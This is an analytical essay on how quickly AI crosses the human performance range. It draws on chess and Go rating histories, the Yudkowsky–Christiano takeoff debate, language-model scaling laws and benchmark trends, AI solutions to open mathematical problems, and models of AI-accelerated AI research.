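Chess has good records because its players have numerical ratings, named after their inventor, Arpad Elo. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how many points the stronger one will score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half:

expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the stronger player's lead in rating points. If she leads by 200, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76, so she should score about 76 points in 100 games. If she scores more, her rating goes up.

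AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives typical ratings of 800 for a beginner, 1,500 for an average player and 2,200 for a professional. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts a strong club player at about 1,800. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2,882, in 2014. The human range is therefore about 2,080 points wide, which implies that Carlsen would lose to a beginner roughly once in 160,000 games. Nobody has checked this directly, and the estimate relies on ratings linked through a long chain of players who mostly face opponents of similar strength.

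### Half a century of computer chess

Alan Turing had to run his chess algorithm by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes a move (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). In 1957, Alex Bernstein's program played complete games on an IBM mainframe. Ten years later, MacHack became the first program to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four.

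The table combines ratings from AI Impacts, Grace's 2013 survey of algorithms, and *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

| Year | Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 |
| 1960s | Typical estimates | 800–1,200 |
| 1980 | Best programs | about 2,000 |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation, a home chess computer | 1,631 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | beat Garry Kasparov, then rated 2,795 |
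| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 |
| 2020 | Best program on the Swedish rating list | 3,558 |

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, in a match of six games, which is too few to establish that programs had become better than people. If we ignore draws, a player rated 100 points below her opponent has a 36% chance of winning each game and about a one in eight chance of winning at least four of the six. AI Impacts therefore estimates that programs overtook people in 2006, when Rybka's rating passed the highest that any human had achieved.

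By this estimate, chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human. The starting date is uncertain because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. Progress through the upper part of the range is better documented, and it was also slow. Programs were as good as strong amateurs in 1980 and took another 26 years to surpass the best professional.

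Chess programs didn't start improving faster or stall when they reached human level. Their Elo ratings rose by about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006 and by about 47 a year from then until 2020. The human range covers three-quarters of the Elo points that programs had gained by 2020, so it doesn't look like a small part of the possible range. It might still be one, since AI Impacts knows of no upper limit to chess performance.

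### What a doubling of computing power bought

Chess programs look ahead through possible moves and judge the positions they reach. Each extra move multiplies the number of positions, so a program needs far more computing power to look slightly further ahead. Thompson and colleagues found that, across programs from 1957 to 2019, ten times as much computing power went with a rating 242 points higher, or about 73 points per doubling. At this rate, crossing the whole human range takes about 400 million times as much computing power.

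These figures overstate hardware's contribution, because programs improved over the same decades as the computers that ran them. Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings, but a comparison across time can't easily separate the effects of hardware and software. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes experiments that separate them by matching old and new versions of the program Stockfish, with extra thinking time standing in for faster hardware. It attributes 30–50% of the progress to computing power and the rest to better algorithms, which is broadly in line with Grace's findings.

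Faster hardware also helps less as programs get stronger. In the 1970s, versions of the chess program Belle gained about 200 rating points for each extra level of search when rated between 1,400 and 2,000, but less above that. But software has improved so much that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, according to a study that Thompson and colleagues cite. With better ideas, machines could therefore have overtaken the best human players several years earlier, even without Deep Blue's special hardware.

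### Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. After one move each, there are about 130,000 possible positions, compared with 400 in chess, so Go programs could not rely on searching as deeply as chess programs did. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go.

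A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board, and each stone makes up for a difference of about one amateur rank. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, though not evenly. In a yearly challenge against strong teenagers, the smallest handicap that let a program win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another point it stayed the same for three years. Most of the programs came from individuals, pairs of programmers or university teams.

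The Google-owned laboratory DeepMind then built AlphaGo, which beat a professional player in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016, and Ke Jie, who was ranked first, in May 2017. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and combined both with a search through possible continuations. An expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in go?* (2016) called it the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search.

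Better hardware explains part of the jump. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors eleven months later. Counting each core as a processor, that is about nine doublings. Grace reports gains of around 100 Elo points per doubling in Go, so nine doublings would add at most about 900 points, and probably fewer because the gains diminish.

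But laptops are a low starting point. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano compared AlphaGo with the best programs of 2012. He estimated that the October 2015 version was four or five stones stronger, about what the old trend would have produced, and that faster hardware accounted for one of those stones. Most of the departure from the trend came later, with AlphaGo Zero.

### Learning without human games

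DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Unlike earlier versions, which first learned from games between human experts, it started with only the rules of Go and played against itself. A single neural network proposed moves and evaluated positions. A search used the network to look ahead and usually found better moves than the network had proposed, and training adjusted the network to propose those moves in future. After three days of training, it played better than any human.

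*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, which implies a lead of about 360 Elo points.

AlphaGo Zero crossed the human range in three days of training, but researchers had needed more than 30 years to get Go programs from beginner level to that point. A takeoff could likewise follow decades of searching for a method that works. Once developers find one, training may carry a system past every human before anyone has used a human-level version.

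A commenter on Yudkowsky's post about AlphaGo Zero tried to compare its learning with humanity's. Suppose 120 million people have played Go seriously, each playing two games a day for 60 years. Together they would have played about five trillion games, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero's five million. But each person would have played only 44,000, so AlphaGo Zero needed more than 100 lifetimes of play to become as good as someone who had played for one. Another commenter objected that people also learn by solving set problems and discussing past games. Measured in games, AlphaGo Zero therefore learned slowly compared with a person who can draw on other people's knowledge, but very quickly compared with the civilisation that produced that knowledge.

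### Evidence for sudden gains by one project?

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the result favoured his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. As he understood it, Hanson expected accumulated knowledge and components from many specialised companies to matter more than a system's architecture, or basic design. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. A single laboratory built it, with a simpler design than its predecessor's.

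Yudkowsky was also impressed that within two years Go programs had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far better than any human. Most of his case for a hard takeoff had rested on AI that redesigns itself, but AlphaGo Zero got better at Go without getting better at designing AI. He concluded that very fast gains don't require self-improvement, and admitted that he would have lost money betting against gains this fast.

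Hanson replied that computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Software that does many different things usually needs a complicated combination of tools, and he expected the same of an AI that could do most of the work in an economy. In an earlier exchange about Go, in *How different AGI software* on Overcoming Bias, he had compared a Go program to a product, which a small team can greatly improve with a single innovation. An AI with human-level competence across the economy would be more like a nation, whose progress is much steadier because it adds up the work of many firms.

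A commenter on that post gave an example, from the board game Arimaa, of how a program can improve a lot without a single big insight. A computer had recently beaten the game's champion for the first time, and the winning program had gained about 400 Elo points over the previous year. A couple of changes contributed about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many small ones supplied the rest.

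Christiano's main answer was that few people had invested in Go before DeepMind, so a large, well-funded project could quickly make gains that nobody had bothered to make earlier. He still thought the jump was impressive. On DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012. At the earlier pace of about 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in five. Christiano allowed at least two years for better hardware and noted that games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences in strength. His best guess was still that AlphaGo Zero arrived about ten years early.

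Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen to measure progress in stones because it made the jump look smaller. Christiano answered that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky's wider complaint, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports it, is that progress may look continuous only after people know which measure to plot. This is less of a problem for Go, because Grace had plotted the trend in advance.

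Chess is a test of Christiano's explanation, because programmers had worked on it intensively for decades. If neglect caused the jump in Go, the same method should have brought a smaller gain in chess. In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, a more general version of its Go program, had learned chess in a day and beaten Stockfish. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish, or about 12 doublings. At a cautious 20 rating points per doubling, that much extra power would have added about 240 points to Stockfish's rating, slightly more than AlphaZero's margin of victory.

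This calculation is very rough, because the two programs ran on different kinds of chip and Stockfish could not have used AlphaZero's. Neural networks did help in chess, and Stockfish adopted one in 2020, but the gain was far smaller than in Go, as Christiano's explanation predicts.

His explanation is less reassuring about neglected methods. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes an argument that AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in Go. As Ngo argued, AI developers may overlook such methods too. Christiano agreed that progress would be extremely fast if AI improved AI research in the way AlphaZero improved at games. He didn't expect this to happen, because he thought large jumps become rarer as a technology matures and more people work on it.

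AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can do without human knowledge when it can practise quickly and find out for certain whether it has won. Go has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days. Medicine and chip-making lack these advantages, since running a trial or building a factory cannot be rushed. Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that Go is a special case, and challenged its supporters to openly state their assumption that AI cannot quickly absorb what people have learned about the world. Language models have since absorbed a great deal of it by reading, so this part of the reply has weakened since 2017.

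### Other tasks, and why the times differ

AI Impacts (2020) collected similar estimates for other tasks. The StarCraft figure comes from its *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). StarCraft is a war game in which both sides move at once and neither can see the whole map. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs in which programs have to name the objects.

| Task | Range crossed | Years |
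|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | about 49 |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | over 30 |
| English draughts (checkers) | Beginner to better than any human | over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | about 21 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

In four of the five tasks, machines took two decades or more to cross the human range, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they cross it quickly. However, most of the tasks are games with long histories, and all the estimates date from 2020.

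Some of the variation comes from the choice of endpoints. An untrained person can name most objects in photographs, so training adds relatively little, mainly the ability to tell apart things like breeds of dog. A chess beginner barely knows the game, while the champion has studied it since childhood. The range from beginner to champion therefore includes years of training as well as differences in talent, whereas Yudkowsky's village idiot and Einstein differ mainly in talent.

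If everyone trained hard at Go and the weakest players ended up ten stones behind the best, programs improving at the old pace of one stone a year would have crossed this narrower range in ten years instead of more than 30. That is closer to Yudkowsky's picture, though a decade is still a soft takeoff.

Investment matters at least as much. The computing power behind leading chess programs grew by about 38% a year, a rate at which a 400-million-fold increase would take about 60 years, though programs crossed the human range sooner than that. Training compute for leading AI models has grown far faster, at four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate the same increase would take only 12 to 14 years. This calculation assumes that other tasks need as much extra computing power as chess did, and nobody knows whether they do. Still, it suggests that an industry could cross a range much faster than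 the half century it took small teams.

Narrow tasks can also make AI progress look more abrupt than it is. Suppose a job consists of ten skills, and AI takes one year to cross the human range in each, but reaches that range at different times over 20 years. AI would overtake humans quickly in each skill, as AlphaGo did in Go, but would take over the whole job gradually. If one system learned all ten skills together, it could take over the whole job within about a year.

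Whether such systems would belong to one project or to many is a separate question, and the language model GPT-3, an early example, gave some support to each side. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, pointed out in 2020 that GPT-3 combined a simple, standard design with a lot of computing power and could do many different tasks without special training for each. Hanson had expected that sort of generality to require complicated combinations of tools. A year later, Kokotajlo judged that GPT-3 had been only a year or two ahead of its competitors.

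## Language models: steady trends and sudden abilities

A few months before OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers found that language models improve very regularly as they grow. Since then, some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly, and by late 2026 AI was solving mathematical problems that had been open for generations.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Developers measure its errors by its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls as a power of the computing power C used in training:

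loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power therefore reduces loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase reduces it by another 11%. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effects of model size and data:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For their own model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both N and D by ten takes about 100 times the computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81. The typical probability the model gives the correct token rises from about 14% to 16%.

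Developers can predict changes in loss well. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes forecasting the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But knowing that loss will fall from 1.94 to 1.81 doesn't let anyone predict whether the larger model will be able to write a working program.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, treats the scaling laws as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because they hold over more than six orders of magnitude without sudden acceleration. But the laws describe how models improve with more computing power and data, so they would not show a feedback loop in the research that improves AI. He also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose almost fivefold. This is weak evidence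 of diminishing returns, because the best models were scoring around 90% by 2025 and couldn't have gained another 16 points.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 got almost every three-digit arithmetic problem wrong until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when accuracy rose sharply. If important abilities arrive like this, an ordinary increase in a model's size could occasionally transform what it can do, which is how Yudkowsky interprets the step from chimpanzees to humans.

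In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) attributed apparent sudden abilities to the way tests are scored. They found that more than 92% of the apparent cases in a large collection of tests came from two measures that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the sudden rise became smooth. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by scoring them more harshly.

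The effect is easy to reproduce with a 20-step task that fails if any step goes wrong. The last column of the table shows the length of task that the model would complete half the time.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all 20 succeed | Task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1% | 3 steps |
| 0.9 | 12% | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 82% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 98% | 693 steps |

A model whose accuracy on each step of a task rises from 0.8 to 0.99 has improved steadily, but someone who looks only at finished tasks sees it go from nearly useless to reliable.

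Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many jumps in test scores don't reflect jumps in the underlying skill. The jumps can still matter, because a partly correct answer is often useless outside a test. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a program with one wrong line may not run. For someone who needs the whole task done, the rise from 1% to 82% is a real change, even if the underlying skill improved gradually.

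Scoring may not explain every case, either. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by loss instead of size. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when scoring gave partial credit. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models. They used this to predict when the ability would appear without the extra training, but only for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Some sudden abilities are therefore predictable, though a fourfold increase in computing power takes only about a year at the pace of recent decades.

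Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection to both sides that no scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount. A small rise in score might therefore be a huge rise in ability or hardly any. The same problem affects the test scores of monkeys and apes, and the objection also applies to every trend below.

### Two measures of recent progress

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, above the trend and five points higher than the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier pace, five points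 is about four months of progress. By comparison, AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to more than ten years of progress in its study of other technologies.

Scores on a single test can change abruptly even when the index rises smoothly. Suppose a model's odds of answering a question on the test correctly double with every three points on the index. Its score would then rise from 5% to 95% over about 25 points, which takes less than two years at the recent pace. This fits Sarma and colleagues' remark that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because models score close to the maximum. If the odds doubled with every point, the same rise would take about seven months.

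The other widely used measure has units that mean something outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from the evaluation group METR, rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR times paid professionals on most of the tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and computer security. It then has an AI model try each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. That is the time a skilled person would need, and AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster.

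Time horizons have grown exponentially, and their doubling time has shortened. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, or 3.6-fold growth a year, and about 131 days since 2023, or sevenfold growth a year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. He had seen reasonable arguments for a much bigger jump that year, perhaps to eight hours by August, but no very large jump followed. The arguments were that developers were training much larger models and using far more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success.

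The table of 20-step tasks suggests why horizons might grow exponentially. If a model's chance of failure at each step falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, the length of task it completes half the time rises about tenfold with each drop. If the failure rate fell by a steady percentage each year, the horizon would therefore grow exponentially. The table doesn't account for real models' ability to notice and correct their mistakes.

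METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. The faster pace since 2023 bends the line upwards, as a hyperbola would, but a single change from one exponential rate to another would also do this. Data from 2026 could have helped to settle the question, but the tasks became too easy to measure the models' horizons precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January she expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March it had already risen from about five hours to about 12. The margin of error on the 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true increase could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 13-fold.

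METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise say that abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, mostly with AI's help, so a further change of slope would not be surprising.

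Measures of real work look less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares the task lengths forecast from METR's trend with the lengths of research tasks that AI completes at OpenAI and Google. For tasks completed 80% of the time, he calculates that the forecast lengths are 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. METR would expect some gap, because its tasks have clear instructions and a computer can mark them, while most real work is messier. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay the trend by less than two years. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, and if he is right, ability at real work is improving more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

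In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### From under 1% to 79% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as success. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the release of Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79%. Astra scored 100% on a different setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

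The Epoch index has no rise as large as this one. At its usual pace, it would have gained nine points over the same eight months. Part of the explanation may be that scores near zero hide progress. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one that succeeds once in 150 both score under 1%, though the second is much closer to being useful. The software around a model also matters, since the adapted setup added almost 30 points to Astra's score. Developers also had a reason to work on this kind of problem once the test was public. That would fit Christiano's explanation of AlphaGo, that large jumps come where few people had tried before. The published scores aren't enough to separate these causes.

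### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a question on which their views would give different forecasts. They chose whether, by 2025, an AI would perform well enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for the world's best school students. Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.

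In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the result shocked mathematicians, few of whom had expected it so soon.

Yudkowsky won, but neither man had expected an AI to win gold, and the result is modest evidence that he was the better forecaster. He had given a gold medal about twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result doubles the odds in his favour. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable should now think there is about a 67% chance that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only about 10%.

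The bet was also about how fast AI would improve, not just whether it would improve in jumps. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems had solved four of that year's six problems and finished one point short of gold, though they took up to three days on a problem, much longer than the students had. Progress between the two contests was quick, but an intermediate system did come first.

### Open problems in mathematics

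According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 AI was solving extremely hard problems written for top experts. Progress on open problems, which have no known answers, was still hard to judge in August 2026, when METR's *Q* (2026) called faster discovery in mathematics likely but difficult to benchmark. That month OpenAI presented solutions to ten problems whose main result nobody had advanced for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that each solution had cost less than $2,000 in computing, but that OpenAI had not disclosed how many attempts failed.

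OpenAI published hundreds more papers on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given its model. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, which the paper very roughly estimates cost between $100 and $1,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving things.

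djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in six months. The earlier record was four in a year, so the pace was 16 times the record. It was also more than the total from 1992 to 2025. By AI Impacts' way of measuring jumps, that is over 30 years of progress at the average earlier rate, in half a year. None of the smooth trends in loss, index points or time horizons contains anything comparable.

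The jump is large partly because mathematicians have already solved the problems that are easy enough for them, so the open ones lie just beyond human ability or further. An AI that improves at a constant pace will solve almost none of them while it is weaker than the best mathematicians. Once it passes them, it can work through a backlog that built up over decades, attempting thousands of problems at the same time. The rate at which it solves problems then jumps, even without a jump in its ability. That rate should fall again when the easier part of the backlog runs out, unless the AI keeps getting better.

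The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved in two stages. It concerns the zeros of a function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros in dispute all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that they lie on its centre line, at ½. For more than a century and a half, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the strip's edge. The October papers, as Leech and colleagues describe, excluded zeros above ⅞ and, by symmetry, below ⅛, which together make up a quarter of the strip. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the whole hypothesis.

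A partial result did come first, as Christiano's view implies, but only about six weeks before the full proof. For more than 160 years before the partial result, nobody had cleared a strip of any fixed width.

### What the two sides can claim

Smooth curves are weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view because it allows for them. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said that some part of any process is always continuous, and that people will be able to find forerunners of the decisive system afterwards. He pointed out that Fermi's team had an almost critical reactor an hour before it had a critical one. He even expected world output to stay on its usual trend until AI abruptly ended it. Smooth curves therefore give his view little support either, but the events of 2026 do bear out his more specific claim that small differences in a system can make large differences in what it achieves.

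Christiano's prediction that there would be many useful intermediate systems has also held up well. GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each had users long before any model could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the top models on the Epoch index are only a few months ahead of their predecessors. He was wrong about how soon some results would come, but a fast trend without large jumps fits his account better than one in which AI stays unimpressive until the last moment.

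The sudden outcomes have so far come mainly in areas where a computer can easily check for success, as in Go. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical uses for the October results but expected such ideas to become useful eventually. In other areas the same models still fall short of an ordinary employee, so their abilities are crossing the human level at different times.

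Yudkowsky's view depends on there being a threshold that matters for power in general and that an AI could cross as quickly as it crossed the one in mathematics. The most likely candidate is work that an AI can't take over until it can do every part. For such work, going from 90% to 99% reliability at each step could matter more than all the earlier progress. Christiano's view is more plausible if people can do the steps the AI gets wrong, because a model that is 90% reliable is then already worth using and the gains arrive gradually.

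## AI systems that help to build AI

Automating the last part of the work could matter most in AI research. As long as people have to do some of the research, AI can speed it up only so far. An AI that could do all of it would be building its own successors as researchers, whereas in chip design, better computers helped engineers design better chips but the engineers stayed the same.

Automating AI research would also greatly increase the number of researchers, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that a company with enough computers to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies. The first AI to match human researchers might take thousands of times as long as an expert to do the same work,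 in which case even ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But the AI would need less time as the software improved.

### When the loop speeds up

Eth and Davidson ask whether the loop could accelerate through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows. The second doubling needs six papers and takes three months, and the third needs 18 papers and takes 4.5 months. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and any number of doublings would take less than eight months in total.

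They measure the difference with a returns parameter, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the last, but there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes the same time. More generally, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the growth equation from the first section, the exponent is then 2 − 1/r, which is above 1 whenever r is above 1.

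The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days and that the number of chips stays the same.

| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time taken, compared with the last doubling | Time to become 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | 4.4 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 1.19 times | 2 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 1.6 times | 0.82 times | 4.7 months |
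| 2.4 | 1.3 times | 0.67 times | 2.9 months |

Even a fading loop could be fast at first. With an r of 0.7, efficiency would still rise about 30-fold in the first year.

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast a field's workforce and its software's efficiency have grown. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which gives a median of 1.4 and a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing systems, and 3.5 for programs that test logical conditions. A preliminary analysis suggests that r for language models is at least as high as for image recognition.

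Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1. The evidence leans that way, but the range for image recognition includes values below 1, at which the loop fades. Counting researchers also misses changes in their quality. Epoch measured the falling cost of training image-recognition systems, but the number of AI researchers a company can have depends on the cost of running them.

### How long each round takes

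With an r of 1.4, infinitely many doublings would fit into five and a half months. That calculation leaves out Ord's point that real improvement comes in rounds, whose length he calls the generation time. He proves that ability becomes infinite at a finite date only if it grows without limit and the lengths of all the future rounds add up to a finite total. If the rounds shrink fast enough, even adding the same small amount of ability in each round is sufficient. Otherwise, no finite gain per round is large enough.

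In the table, five loops start with an ability of 1 and a first round of six months.

| Length of successive rounds (months) | Gain per round | After 6 months | After 12 | After 18 | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 6 | doubles | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| always 6 | ×2, ×4, ×8, ×16 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 … (6 ÷ round number) | doubles | 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 1.1 billion |
| 6, 3, 1.5, then always 1 | doubles | 2 | 16 | 1,024 | 65,536 |
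| 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 … (halving) | doubles | 2 | infinite | – | – |

Only the loop whose rounds halve in length reaches infinity in a finite time. The rounds in the third row also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, because their total length (6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 + ... months) grows without limit.

The second and third rows show growth that is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. Ord thinks researchers have neglected this class of growth. The equation in the first section can't produce it, because any exponent above 1 makes growth reach infinity at a finite date. Ord argues that once a model includes rounds, faster-than-exponential growth normally takes this form.

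The fourth row is the most realistic because every loop probably has some minimum time. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but a better way of training models takes months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of the system, so they should soon run out of gains. Ord therefore thinks growth could plausibly speed up while the rounds shorten, then settle into a fast exponential, and finally level off.

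A hard takeoff does not require ability to grow to infinity. Ord points out that if AI did no more than make research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress. Early measurements would not show which path the loop was on, because all five loops in the table have the same ability after six months.

### What the laboratories measured in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks that METR staff spent working at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including unreleased models' scores. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

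Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

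Unreleased models help to show whether the pace of progress changed or ability jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos, with the same pace before and after. Including the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend.

METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if that is right, AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

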